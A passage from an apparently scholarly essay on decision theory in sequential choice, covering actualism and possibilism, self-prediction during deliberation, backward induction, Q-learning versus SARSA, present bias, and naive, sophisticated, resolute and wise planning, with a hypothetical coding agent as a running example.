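Jackson and Pargetter accept part of each position. They hold that the professor ought to agree and write the review, and also that she ought not to agree. The first obligation comes from comparing whole courses of action, and the second from comparing what she can do today. To hold both, they have to give up the principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.

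Christopher Woodard gives a case that doesn't involve morality, which the encyclopedia also discusses. Smith would enjoy a trip, but he is afraid of flying and would not board the plane if he bought a ticket. Buying the ticket looks foolish. Possibilists can again say that he ought to buy it and fly, and that he ought not to buy it given that he won't fly. Only the second claim helps Smith decide whether to buy the ticket. So actualists seem right that predicted failure matters when choosing a first step. The possibilist verdict still fairly describes where Smith's fault lies, and it gives him a reason to address his fear.

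Both camps usually write as if there were a definite fact about what the professor would do. Cohen and Timmerman deny this, arguing that a free choice needs an open future, so before she chooses there is only a probability, between 0 and 1, that she would write the review. They also point out that people's judgments depend on the stakes. People tend to side with the actualists, and want Stella to do nothing, when the first injection alone would kill a patient who could otherwise live with his illness. But if the illness will kill him tomorrow anyway, they tend to side with the possibilists and want her to give the first injection.

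A weighted average reproduces this pattern. If p is the probability that the agent will follow through, starting is better than declining when

```
p > (second best − worst) / (best − worst)
```

The professor's threshold is 60/100, or 0.6. If a cure is worth 100, lasting illness 90 and death 0, Stella should begin only if she is more than 90% sure of giving the second injection. If the illness will kill the patient tomorrow, so that doing nothing is worth perhaps 1, a probability just above 1% is enough. An agent need only be unsure of what it would do to use the rule, and doesn't have to accept any view about free will or the open future.

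### Whether deliberation rules out prediction

The rule assumes that an agent can give probabilities to its own choices. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi have argued that an agent can't give any probabilities to the options it is currently deliberating about. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes this strong thesis from a weaker one, on which a deliberating agent only avoids giving any of its current options a probability of 0 or 1.

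Their case begins with bets. Someone whose probability for rain is two thirds will think 10 a fair price for a ticket that pays 15 if it rains, and 4 a fair price for one that pays 6, because the odds are the same. Her attitude to the two tickets differs if they pay out when she herself does A, which is worth 4 less to her than the alternative, B. The first ticket would bring a net gain of 5, enough to make A the better choice, so she buys it and does A. The second would gain her only 2, so she turns it down and does B. Since she accepts one bet and rejects the other at identical odds, Spohn concludes that she isn't guided by a probability for A.

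Rabinowicz finds a hidden premise in this argument. She should buy the first ticket only if she is sure she will then do A, and betting on an act is different from deciding to do it. If she is sure because she is certain of her own rationality, she assigns an option a probability of 1, which even the weak thesis forbids.

The argument doesn't need the certainty. If the offer of a bet makes her even somewhat more likely to do A, no bet can measure how likely A was before the offer. Rabinowicz accepts this, but he infers that bets can't always measure her probabilities, not that she has none.

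Levi also argues that if an agent had probabilities for its own options, the rules of rational choice would have no purpose. Consistency, he claims, would force the agent to be certain of choosing rationally. It would then no longer regard its bad options as possible, and a rule against choosing them would have nothing left to rule out. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, replies that a rational agent needn't be certain of choosing rationally, since whether it is rational is a question of fact on which its evidence is never complete. And even an agent that is certain of this may not yet know which choice is rational. While it is still deliberating, it hasn't worked everything out, so the bad options remain possible as far as it can tell.

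Hájek also argues that the strong thesis has odd consequences. Someone may think in the afternoon that she is as likely to have red wine as white with her dinner. On the strong thesis, these probabilities disappear when she picks up the wine list at seven and return only once she has ordered, though she has learned nothing in the meantime to justify either change. Hájek thinks a deliberating agent usually has more evidence than anyone else about what it will choose, including its past choices and any slight leaning it notices in itself, although some say it has none. He follows the philosopher James Joyce, who holds that an agent's own decision produces evidence about what it will do, and that this evidence overrides any evidence an onlooker could have.

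In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, his reply to Rabinowicz, Levi maintains the thesis and objects that Rabinowicz's weak version is still too strong, and false.

Spohn's simplest point still partly holds. An agent choosing between A and B compares what each would bring, and its probability of choosing A plays no part in the comparison. Rabinowicz answers that such probabilities can still be useful, for instance when deciding how much thought to give an option that looks both unattractive and unlikely. Either way, the agent takes the highest-valued option at its current node, and uses its probabilities to average over the options only when it evaluates later nodes.

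The thesis hardly restricts estimates of later choices. Levi says that an agent at the first stage of a problem may assign probabilities to what it will choose at the second, just as it would for another person's choices. Rabinowicz explains one complication. Suppose the coding agent gives a probability of 0.4 to rolling back later if it starts tonight, and of 0 if it doesn't. If it also had an overall probability for rolling back, say 0.1, it could divide 0.1 by 0.4 to get a probability of 0.25 for starting tonight. So if it can have no probability for starting, it can have no overall probability for rolling back either.

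As Rabinowicz notes, the strong thesis concerns only unconditional probabilities. The average instead uses p(a | n), the probability that the agent makes choice a given that it reaches node n. The coding agent can judge how likely it is to roll back if it starts and the tests fail, without having an opinion on whether it will start. Sequential choice could therefore work in much the same way even if Spohn and Levi were right.

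*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) claims that a free agent's choice can't always be predicted, even by someone who knows everything about the agent and its situation, and even if the agent uses no randomness. If so, some later choices will stay uncertain however well the agent knows itself. Researchers have begun to measure how well language models know themselves in practice.

### A node that only a mistake can reach

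Predicting a later choice gets harder when the agent would reach the node only by doing something it shouldn't. Game theorists know the problem from the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or pass. In this short version the first number is Ann's payoff and the second is Ben's:

```
Ann ── pass ── Ben ── pass ── Ann ── pass ── 2, 4
 │              │              │
stop           stop           stop
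 │              │              │
1, 0           0, 2           3, 1
```

At the last node Ann gets 3 by stopping and 2 by passing, so she stops. Ben can foresee this, so he expects 1 from passing and 2 from stopping, and he stops. Ann can foresee that too, so she stops at once to get 1 rather than 0. Ann ends up with 1 and Ben with 0, although both would have done better by passing to the end.

Suppose Ann passes on her first turn. Ben planned to stop because he expected Ann, being rational, to stop at the last node. But by the same reasoning, a rational Ann would have stopped already, so the theory he was using to predict her has just failed. If he now thinks that she will pass again with probability q, passing is worth 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q to him, which is more than 2 when q is above one third. And if Ann expects him to reason like this, passing on her first turn may not be a mistake.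 She gets 3 if he passes and 0 if he doesn't, so passing is better for her than stopping when she thinks he will pass with a probability above one third. The conclusion that a rational Ann stops at once relied on a prediction about Ben that her passing could undermine.

In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), Robert Aumann proved that the argument from the end is still valid if it is common knowledge that all the players are rational. In a game where each player sees every earlier move, they will then reach the backward-induction outcome. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) sets out the model behind the theorem. The model has a set of possible states, which each player's knowledge divides into groups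 of states that the player can't tell apart. A player knows something if it is true in every state in the group containing the actual state. Players always know their own strategies, but may not know each other's.

Aumann's assumption covers every node, including those the players know they will never reach. Ann would stop at the last node because she is rational there. Ben knows this, so he would stop at his node. Ann knows that Ben knows it, so she stops at the first node. Knowledge in this model can't be mistaken, so Ben never sees her pass in any state where the assumption holds.

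Critics accept the proof but question whether the assumption describes what rational players would think. Binmore argues in *Rationality and Backward Induction* that rational players need not stick to their backward-induction strategies after a departure from the expected path. The theorem requires that Ann would stop at the last node if play got there. But play gets there only if she has first passed, and the most natural way to imagine her passing is to suppose that she doesn't reason as Aumann's players do. The survey *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* lists papers that seem to contradict one another. Some conclude that common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction, some that such common knowledge is problematic or even inconsistent in sequential games, and some that the standard models leave out something essential.

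Much of the conflict comes from the word "knowledge". If players are merely certain of each other's rationality, meaning they give it a probability of 1, they can be wrong, and then outcomes other than the backward-induction one become possible. One of the critics later conceded, in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), that Aumann's claim can be justified if knowledge is suitably reinterpreted. On this reading, the theorem and the objection are compatible, because Aumann shows what follows if nothing could shake the players' confidence in one another, while Ben has to decide what to think after that confidence has been shaken.

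The debate about deliberation also bears on common knowledge of rationality, which implies that each player knows she is rational, and so knows in advance that she won't take an irrational option. On the weak thesis, she can't know this while she is choosing. Rabinowicz suggests that in games where everyone moves once, players need only believe that the others are rational. This isn't enough when a player moves more than once, because Ann's first choice may depend on whether she trusts herself to choose rationally at the last node.

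A single agent can face the same difficulty without an opponent. Suppose the coding agent is unsure how reliable it is. It thinks there is a 90% chance that it is careful and makes the wrong choice 1% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is careless and makes the wrong choice half the time. Its probability of a wrong choice at any node is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 6%, far below the one third at which it should no longer start the rewrite. But suppose it has this job only because it overlooked an instruction that afternoon to leave the job to a colleague. A careless agent is much more likely to have done that, so its probability of being careless rises to about 85%. Its probability of a wrong choice after a failed test rises to about 43%, which is above one third, so it should now leave the program alone.

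If the agent's mistakes were independent and equally likely, it could learn nothing about its choices at night from the afternoon's error, and backward induction could use a fixed probability of error at each node. If mistakes come from a lasting trait, the probability of error at a node depends on how the agent got there. The value of being in a situation then also depends on the agent's record, so the description of the situation must include that record for the Bellman equation to apply.

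In *Backward induction and beliefs about oneself*, Michael Bacharach (1992) raises a different worry about the single agent. Working backwards relies on what the agent believes it will later believe. With three choices in a row, the agent at the first must have a view of what it will believe at the second about what it will do at the third, and every further choice adds a layer of belief. Because people's beliefs go only so many layers deep, Bacharach argues, the usual justification of backward induction fails for long problems, even with one person and no opponent. He proposes to revise the notion of rational choice along the lines of a theory of knowledge in which a belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can defend it. Presumably a person could then choose rationally by using a method that reliably finds good plans, without having all the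 layers of belief.

### Learning from one's own conduct

Some programs work without nested beliefs. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns how much each action is worth in each situation. The designer still has to decide how a later choice should count, and two of the best-known methods differ on this.

Both keep a running estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step the program has received a reward r and landed in a new situation s′. It then moves the old estimate a little way towards a target:

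```
Q-learning:  target = r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)
SARSA:       target = r + Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action it takes next
```

(Designers often multiply the second term by a number slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less.) SARSA is named for the sequence its update uses: state, action, reward, state, action. Q-learning values the new situation by its best action, even if the program then does something else, whereas SARSA uses the action the program actually takes. Over many visits, SARSA's estimate therefore settles near the weighted average. If the program finishes one time in four after the coding agent's tests fail, Q-learning will value that situation at 60 and SARSA at about 45. Neither method calculates a probability of its own mistakes, but SARSA's estimate comes to reflect them through experience.

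The usual illustration is a grid with four rows and twelve columns. A program starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Each move scores −1, but moving onto the cliff scores −100 and returns the program to the start. To keep exploring, the program makes a random move 10% of the time, choosing equally among the four directions, so each time it moves from a square beside the cliff, it has a 2.5% chance of going over.

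The shortest route runs along the edge and takes 13 moves. Eleven of them start beside the cliff, so the chance of falling on any one attempt is 1 − 0.975¹¹, or about 24%. The table gives the total reward, or return, for three routes. The last column counts only the random moves that go straight over the cliff, since the others reduce the return only slightly.

| Route | Return with no random moves | Average return with random moves |
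|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | −13 | −47 |
| One row further up | −15 | −18 |
| Along the top row | −17 | −20 |

Q-learning learns to walk along the cliff edge because it calculates values as if every later move will be the best one, and an agent that always makes the best move never falls. But while it is still exploring, it keeps falling. SARSA's values include those falls, so it learns to stay farther from the edge and does much better during training.

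If the random moves stop after training, the edge is worth −13, and Q-learning has found the best route for the program to follow from then on. If the designer gradually reduces the random moves to zero while learning continues, SARSA moves to the edge as well. The choice of method also matters when people interrupt a program while it learns, because SARSA's estimates include the effects of the interruptions.

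Each method can mislead a program whose later choices differ from those the method assumes. Q-learning sends a clumsy program along the edge. SARSA can keep a program away from the edge even after it stops being clumsy, because the program learned its low estimates for the edge when it still fell, and it can't correct them without going near the edge again.

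## Choosing when later preferences will differ

An agent that predicts its later choices perfectly can still face a problem, because it may later want something different from what it wants now. Johanna Thoma's *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) describes someone who likes to stream a television series during her afternoon coffee break. If she watches one episode, she has an interesting break and finishes her work. If she watches none, she finishes her work but has a boring break. If she watches two, she doesn't finish her work.

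```
□ start of the break
├── watch nothing ............... no episodes
└── watch an episode
    └── □ ─┬─ stop .............. one episode
           └─ watch another ..... two episodes
```

Her ranking changes during the break and then changes back:

| When | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first episode | one | none | two |
| After the first episode | two | one | none |
| After the second episode | one | none | two |

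If she is naive, she starts the first episode intending to stop after it, but by the end she prefers to continue, so she watches two. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and recognizes that her real choice is between none and two, so she watches none. If she is resolute, she decides to watch one episode and stops after it, even though by then she would rather continue.

The sophisticated result is puzzling because she prefers one episode to none at every point in the story, yet she avoids the worst outcome only by giving up that episode.

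The economist Robert Strotz described two of these patterns in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He imagined a person who plans how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over time and can revise the plan later. If she doesn't realise that she will keep revising it, Strotz calls her a spendthrift, his version of the naive agent. If she does realise, she can precommit by removing or penalising a later option now, or she can look for the best plan among those she will actually follow. Strotz calls this second approach consistent planning, and later writers call it sophisticated choice.

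The philosopher Edward McClennen added resolute choice in 1990. As Lotito's *Resolute Choice in interaction* describes McClennen's work, a sophisticated agent plans only what its later choices will allow, while a resolute agent chooses later according to the plan it has made.

### Present bias

Strotz traced the problem to how people discount the future. Someone may look forward to drinking champagne on 26 September because it is her birthday, or because the day is close. As the date approaches, the birthday matters just as much as before, but closeness matters more, which can upset a plan. Strotz showed that in his model a person will confirm her earlier plans only if she discounts all future dates at a constant rate. She then gives 1958 the same weight relative to 1957 whether she is looking ahead from 1956 or deciding in 1957.

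People don't seem to discount like that. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, ask the reader to choose between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They think almost everyone would choose the seven hours if asked in February, and that most people would put the work off when 1 April came. They call this pattern present bias and represent it with a formula that goes back to Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak in 1968. Written from the standpoint of period t, it is:

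```
Uₜ = uₜ + β · ( δ · uₜ₊₁ + δ² · uₜ₊₂ + δ³ · uₜ₊₃ + … )
```

- uₜ is what the agent enjoys or suffers in period t.
- δ is the ordinary discount for each period of delay, at most 1.
- β is the weight the agent gives to everything that isn't happening now. If β is 1, the agent discounts at a constant rate, and if β is below 1, it has a present bias.

With β at one half and δ at 1, the seven hours count as 3.5 in February and the eight hours as 4, so the agent plans to work on 1 April. On that day, the seven hours count as 7 and the eight hours, two weeks away, still count as 4, so the agent prefers to wait.

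The same formula shows when an agent will change its mind about rewards. Suppose it can have a small reward S or wait k periods longer for a large one, L. While both are still in the future, it prefers L if δᵏL is greater than S. When S becomes available, it takes S if S is greater than βδᵏL. So it will plan to wait for L but then take S whenever S lies between βδᵏL and δᵏL.

Even a slight present bias can reverse an agent's choice. *Sophisticated present bias*, a set of worked examples, offers an agent with β and δ both at 0.95 a choice between $100 next week and $110 the week after. Today these are worth 90.25 and 94.31 to the agent, so it plans to wait. Next week they will be worth 100 and 99.28, so it will take the $100.

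### Four films

Foresight can make things worse for such an agent, as an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin shows. A person has a coupon for one film on any of the next four Saturdays. The cinema will show a mediocre film worth 3, then a good one worth 5, a great one worth 8 and finally one with Johnny Depp worth 13. Again β is one half and δ is 1, so she counts any later film at half its worth. If she hasn't used the coupon by the fourth Saturday, she uses it then.

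| Saturday | Value of going now | Value of waiting, if naive | Value of waiting, if sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The naive agent always believes that she will wait for the Depp film, which is worth 6.5 to her in advance. She waits for two weeks, but on the third Saturday she sees that day's film instead, because it is worth 8 to her.

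The sophisticated agent works up from the bottom of the table. On the third Saturday she would take the 8. On the second, waiting would therefore be worth half of 8, or 4, so she would take the 5. On the first, waiting would be worth half of 5, or 2.5, so she takes the 3.

She would prefer the naive agent's film even as she settles for the mediocre one, since half of 8 is more than 3. But she can't get it by waiting, because her second-week self won't wait for it. Lotito reports a general result of this kind, which Paul Grout published in 1982. In any tree with at least three choice nodes, an agent can have changing preferences under which all of its selves prefer the naive outcome to the sophisticated one.

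Even a small bias can lead a sophisticated agent to a much worse outcome. Suppose that the cinema shows a film every week for a year, that each is 10% better than the last, and that β is 0.9. Each week, the agent values next week's film at 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times the current one. She would therefore go in the second-last week rather than wait for the last. Because she predicts this, she would also go the week before, and so on back to the first week. She sees the first film, although the last is about 129 times as good. A naive agent with the same bias waits until the second-last week and loses only 9%.

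Foresight has the opposite effect when the unpleasant part comes first. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's companion example, a person must write a report on one of the four Saturdays and miss that week's film. Without a present bias, she would write it on the first Saturday and miss the film worth 3. The naive agent keeps postponing it, because half of next week's loss is always smaller than this week's, and misses the Depp film. The sophisticated agent knows that if she hasn't written the report before the third Saturday, she will put it off until the fourth. So she writes it on the second Saturday and misses only the film worth 5.

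O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when a task must be done exactly once, a sophisticated agent never does it later than a naive one with the same preferences. When the costs are immediate and the rewards come later, acting earlier never leaves her worse off in the long run. When the rewards are immediate, acting earlier often leaves her worse off, but it can also protect her from a loss. Suppose the third film were worth 20 but came with a hangover worth −25 the next day. On the third Saturday, the naive agent would count the hangover as only −12.5, so she would value going at 7.5 and waiting at 6.5. She would go and end up with −5 in the long run. The sophisticated agent would foresee this and go on the first Saturday instead, for a value of 3.

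These verdicts need a standard, since a person's selves at different times disagree about what is good. O'Donoghue and Rabin judge outcomes from an imaginary earlier period in which the person has nothing to decide and weighs all later periods equally. Strotz similarly would trust someone today to decide how much to save and spend over the rest of her life, as long as the plan started a couple of years from now. Both proposals favor the preferences a person has when calm over those she has when tempted, a substantive judgment that doesn't follow from the formula.

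Most people are probably somewhere between naive and sophisticated. O'Donoghue and Rabin mention that a person may know of her bias but underestimate it. In the film example, a small difference in her estimate can change the outcome. If the agent thinks her later selves will have β = 0.6, she expects to give in on the third Saturday, since 0.6 × 13 = 7.8 is less than 8, and she takes the 3 at once. If she thinks β will be 0.65, she expects to hold out for the 13 but ends up taking the 8.

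### Paying to bind the later self

The sophisticated film-goer would like to make sure now that she will see the Depp film. The most she should pay for that is the difference between two values, both as she sees them now:

```
highest price = value of the plan she could bind herself to
                − value of what she expects to get without binding herself
```

On the first Saturday, a guarantee of seeing the Depp film is worth 6.5 to her, and without a bond she gets 3, so she should pay up to 3.5 for the bond immediately. If she pays later, she should agree to up to 7, because her bias also halves later costs. The naive agent would pay nothing, since she expects to see the Depp film anyway. The bond is in fact worth 6.5 − 4 = 2.5 to her, because what she would actually get without it is worth 4.

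A bond can be much smaller than the damage it prevents. The film-goer needs only a fine of slightly more than 1.5 for using the coupon on the third Saturday. The fine lowers the value of going that week from 8 to just below 6.5, so her third-week self will wait. Her second-week self can then count on the Depp film and prefers it to the film worth 5. Her first-week self also prefers it to the film worth 3, so she waits for the Depp film and never pays the fine.

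People use both penalties and restrictions to bind their later choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a pension scheme that takes contributions directly from a worker's pay, charges a penalty for withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. Strotz had his nine-month academic salary paid over twelve months, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. He also thought that joining the army, or perhaps marrying, might be the strongest such device open to most people. The television viewer can bind her later choices by watching nothing, but her break will be boring.

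Strotz thought the real puzzle was why people don't bind themselves more often. His answer was uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities, which makes people willing to pay to keep options open. The coding agent from the earlier sections illustrates the trade-off. Without a bond, an agent that presses on after a quarter of failed tests values starting at 72.5. If it could make a rollback automatic after a fail, starting would be worth 80, so it should pay up to 7.5. (An agent that always presses on would leave the program alone and get 70, so it should pay up to 10.)

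Now suppose that one failure in ten comes from a fault in the tests, and that the agent would discover this before choosing. In those cases finishing would be worth 100, and an agent without a bond would finish. For that agent, the value of starting rises to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 45) = 75.25. The bound agent rolls back after every failure, so its value for starting is still 80, and the bond is now worth only 4.75. If more than about 27% of failures were false alarms, the agent should refuse the bond even if it were free.

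### The case for keeping the plan

A resolute agent gets the benefit of a bond without buying one. The television viewer watches only the one episode she planned, and the film-goer sees the Depp film. McClennen bases his defence of resolute choice on such comparisons. In the television case, Thoma explains, every self prefers the resolute outcome to the sophisticated one, because the viewer prefers one episode to none both before and after watching it. McClennen compares this to cooperation between people, in which each gives up something and all do better than if each had looked after only herself.

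David Gauthier reaches a similar view using David Hume's example of two farmers whose fields ripen at different times. Each would gain from the other's help. The farmer whose field ripens first would like to promise help in return. But once his harvest is in, he will have no reason to keep the promise, and his neighbour knows this, so neither helps the other. Gauthier concludes that it is rational to follow the way of deliberating that best serves one's preferences, even when it requires an act that doesn't serve them best.

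Under his test, an agent may break a promise only if keeping it would leave him worse off than never having made it. The test also applies to resolutions. Without a resolution, the television viewer would have behaved as a sophisticated agent and watched nothing. If she keeps her resolution, she watches one episode. Even after the first episode, when she wants a second, she prefers one to none, so under the test she should stop.

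The test would let her drop the resolution if the programme turned out so badly that she wished she had watched nothing, so following it isn't mere stubbornness. But the test implies that an agent should carry out a harmful intention that someone has already rewarded it for forming, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

### Acting on a preference one no longer has

When the viewer reaches for the remote control, she has already watched the first episode, so stopping now can't help her get it. She wants to watch a second, and the argument for stopping appeals to what she wanted half an hour ago. Michael Bratman called the worry about obeying such earlier wishes "the dead hand of the past".

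Thoma makes this objection to Gauthier. Gauthier's farmers want the same things throughout, so they can all agree on which way of deliberating serves them best. But the viewer's preferences change, so the standard for judging ways of deliberating changes too. After the first episode, the way of deliberating that serves her best is one that lets her watch two.

Gauthier later replied that a tempted person usually keeps her preferences about later occasions. Even while she wants a second episode today, she prefers to watch only one tomorrow, so a rule of always resisting would serve her better than a rule of always giving in. But as Thoma notes, a rule of resisting every time except today would serve her better still, and taking good means to one's ends doesn't rule out that exception.

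Gauthier's defenders could say that anyone who makes one exception will make more. If giving in today makes her more likely to give in tomorrow, she could lose tomorrow's work as well as today's by watching the second episode. That may be true of many people, and it would be a good reason to stop. But that reason would depend on what she wants now, so a sophisticated agent could act on it too, and it doesn't support resolute choice.

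Thoma also rejects the comparison with cooperation. If the selves are as separate as two people, the later self never agreed to anything, because it did not yet exist. It is like a farmer who comes back from a rest to find that his neighbour has harvested the other half of his field, uninvited, hoping for help in return. He may think it decent to help, but he breaks no agreement if he doesn't. If the selves are instead stages of one person, she has simply changed her mind, and insisting on the earlier plan is like forcing help on a neighbour who no longer wants it. McClennen needs selves close enough for the resolution to be the later one's own, yet separate enough for the earlier one's wishes to still count, and Thoma doesn't see how they could be both.

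Strotz had already compared a person's separate selves over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the income from an estate and one brother dies each year, so that control keeps passing on. The philosopher Brian Hedden has since defended a general view of this kind, called time-slice rationality, on which what an agent ought rationally to do depends only on its beliefs and preferences at that moment. Its past and future preferences bind it no more than other people's do. The agent may care about its other selves, as it may care about strangers, but rationality doesn't require it to.

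On this view, the viewer who watches nothing and the one who watches two may each have acted rationally at every step. They did badly in the way two people can when each chooses sensibly but neither can trust the other. The view explains why the tempted self feels no pull from the old plan. It also means that Hedden cannot call someone irrational for abandoning every plan she makes, as long as she prefers to do so each time.

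Despite his phrase about the dead hand, Bratman thinks that plans have some authority, since people can achieve little without them. He also holds that a planner should care how she will see matters when the plan is over. The viewer, for example, will again rank one episode above two after her break, so she will regret watching a second. Appealing to a preference she will soon have seems less strange than obeying one she has lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Bratman has recently moved away from the idea that a rational agent acts against her current preferences. He now suggests that she may be under rational pressure to change them.

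Thoma argues that preferences may misrepresent what an agent really cares about. The viewer may want to finish her work just as much during the episode as before it, but the screen temporarily distorts her judgment. In that case she should stop because stopping serves her ends, and she needs no theory of resolution. If her deeper concerns really have changed, Thoma thinks the arguments for resolution fail. Thoma allows an exception when those concerns leave open whether one episode or two is better. A policy of sticking to one answer can then keep the viewer from ending up with no episodes, which is definitely worse than one.

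To identify temptation, an agent has to ask whether its later self sees something that the earlier one couldn't, not just whether the new preference will pass. In an example that Thoma takes from Chrisoula Andreou, a woman resolves, after careful thought, to give birth without an epidural, then asks for one during labour. Her new preference is as temporary as the wish for a second episode, but it may well be the better guide to what she cares about. Under a rule that always favours the calm, earlier self, she would refuse the injection.

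Thoma's doctoral dissertation, *Advice for the Steady* (2017), extends the argument to standard decision theory. She thinks the theory's main requirements, including the rule that an agent should always choose what it most prefers, apply only to agents who want their ways of choosing to stay stable over time. If she is right, the case that rationality requires sophisticated choice of everyone is no stronger than the case that it requires resolute choice.

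The case for resolution seems strongest as advice on what sort of agent to become, because someone choosing a character in advance has good reason to be someone who keeps plans. The viewer holding the remote control already has a character, so the same argument gives her much less reason to keep her plan.

### Whether an agent can hold to a resolution

Some economists treat a preference as only a disposition to choose. On that view, no one can act against her preferences, and a viewer who stops after one episode didn't prefer to watch a second. The dispute therefore depends on treating preferences, as Thoma does, as attitudes that an agent can fail to act on.

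Even then, wanting to be resolute doesn't make an agent resolute. McClennen thinks an agent can plausibly manage it when failing would leave both the earlier and the later self worse off. This is true of the viewer. If she knew that she always gives in, she would watch nothing, which is what her later self likes least. But once the first episode is over, her later self has nothing more to lose by giving in that day. The condition explains why both selves would want the ability to be resolute, but not how an agent comes to have it.

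An agent can predict whether it will keep a resolution, just as it predicts other events. Suppose that before the break the viewer values watching one episode at 100, none at 60 and two at 0. She is then in the same position as Professor Procrastinate, and should start only if she is more than 60% sure she will keep her resolution to stop after one. An agent that starts because it has resolved to stop, without asking how often it keeps its resolutions, is still choosing naively.

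### Wise choice

Rabinowicz (2020), in *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, proposes a rule for "wise" agents. A wise agent uses backward induction, as a sophisticated agent does, but like a resolute agent it rejects separability, the principle that what is rational at a node depends only on what can still happen from there. It accepts that its earlier acts and the plan it has adopted can affect what it would be rational to do later.

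Wise choice also drops resolute choice's assumption that an agent can treat a decision tree as just a list of complete plans. Rabinowicz doesn't think an agent can always ignore that it will have to choose again along the way.

He designed the rule mainly for agents whose preferences stay the same but violate the axioms of expected utility. Such violations can also make an agent's later choices conflict with its plans. The rule predicts a later choice from the agent's present preferences, assuming that it has reached that node in a particular way. To apply the idea to the television viewer, whose tastes change, we have to base the prediction on the preferences she will have after the first episode, given that she resolved to watch only one.

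Suppose that after the first episode, watching a second will be worth 10 more to her than stopping, but she also dislikes breaking a resolution to stop. If that dislike counts for 12, she predicts that she will stop, so she makes the resolution and starts the first episode. If it counts for 5, she predicts that she will go on, so she watches nothing. A sophisticated agent who leaves the resolution out of its prediction would watch nothing in both cases, and a resolute agent would start the first episode in both.

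A critic might say that this is just sophisticated choice with a better description of the outcomes. "Two episodes" and "two episodes after resolving to watch one" are different outcomes for this viewer, and once the tree separates them, ordinary backward induction gives the same answer. Rabinowicz agrees that the outcomes can be redescribed this way but thinks doing so has drawbacks and limits. One likely drawback is that if outcomes may include anything about how the agent arrived at them, almost any pattern of choice can count as consistent, so the theory rules out very little.

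Wise choice handles weak resolve better than resolute choice does. It doesn't explain why a past plan should influence a later choice, because it takes the strength of that influence as given. If plans don't influence an agent at all, wise choice recommends the same actions as sophisticated choice.

### Telling the rules apart from outside

A single choice often reveals little about whether an agent is present-biased or foresees its own bias. In the example with $100 and $110, the naive and the sophisticated agent both end up with the $100 and differ only in what they expected. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a sophisticated agent has a weekend to write a paper. Saturday would be the best time, but she knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday and miss the best sport on television, so she writes it on Friday night. An observer could easily mistake this for a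 lack of present bias.

Buying a bond is better evidence, because neither a naive agent nor a resolute one sees a need for it. A purchase therefore suggests that the agent foresees its own change of mind and doesn't trust itself to resist it. Refusing a bond shows much less. *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination* (Freeman, 2016) cites field studies in which only 28% and 35% of people took up a free commitment device. The others may have been naive, but they may also have had stable preferences or wanted to keep their options open.

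The published version of this work, Freeman (2021), in *Revealing Naïveté and Sophistication from Procrastination and Preproperation*, gives a test that needs no bonds. The observer adds an option and watches what happens when the agent doesn't use it. An unused option can make a naive agent act later but never earlier, and it can make a sophisticated agent act earlier but never later. The films show how this works. Suppose the agent hears about the coupon only on the second Saturday, and the cinema varies its programme:

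| Films on offer | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 now, 8 next week | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 now, 13 in two weeks | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 5 now, 8 next week, 13 in two weeks | 8 | 5 | 13 |

Adding the 13 to the first programme makes the naive agent wait in the hope of seeing it, but she then takes the 8 instead. Adding the 8 to the second programme makes the sophisticated agent take the 5 at once, because she knows she would give in to the 8 next week.

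The resolute agent's choices in this table are the same as those of someone whose preferences never change. An observer has to vary the agent's history to tell them apart. A resolute agent who first hears of the coupon on the third Saturday, when the 8 is showing and the 13 is still to come, takes the 8, but one who had already planned to see the 13 waits for it. Naive and sophisticated agents take the 8 either way. A wise agent also chooses differently once it has a plan, but only where the plan influences it strongly enough. Otherwise, it avoids the temptation or buys a bond, which a resolute agent would not do.

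The observer could also ask the agent what it expects to do and compare the answer with what it does. A naive agent's forecasts will err toward what it now wants to do later. Freeman warns that asking may change the result, because someone who has predicted her own conduct may act to make the prediction come true.

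## Attitudes to risk and incomplete preferences

The television viewer's plan failed because her tastes changed during the break. If an agent cares about the spread of an option's outcomes as well as their average, its plan can fail even when its tastes, beliefs and attitude to risk stay the same.

### A lottery in two stages

The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example in 1953. In a version with modest sums, an official draws one of 100 numbered tickets but at first announces only whether the number is above 34. If it is, the agent gets $2,400. Otherwise, the agent chooses between a sure $2,400 and a gamble that pays nothing if the ticket is number 1 and $2,500 if it is any other remaining ticket.

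```
○ draw
├── tickets 35–100 (0.66) ................... $2,400
└── tickets 1–34 (0.34)
    └── □ ─┬─ take the sure sum ............. $2,400
           └─ gamble ── ○ ─┬─ tickets 2–34 .. $2,500
                           └─ ticket 1 ...... $0
```

The philosopher Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends a theory called risk-weighted expected utility, which gives an agent an attitude to risk alongside its utilities and probabilities. To value an option, the agent lists the outcomes from worst to best, starts from the worst, and adds each possible improvement with a weight:

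```
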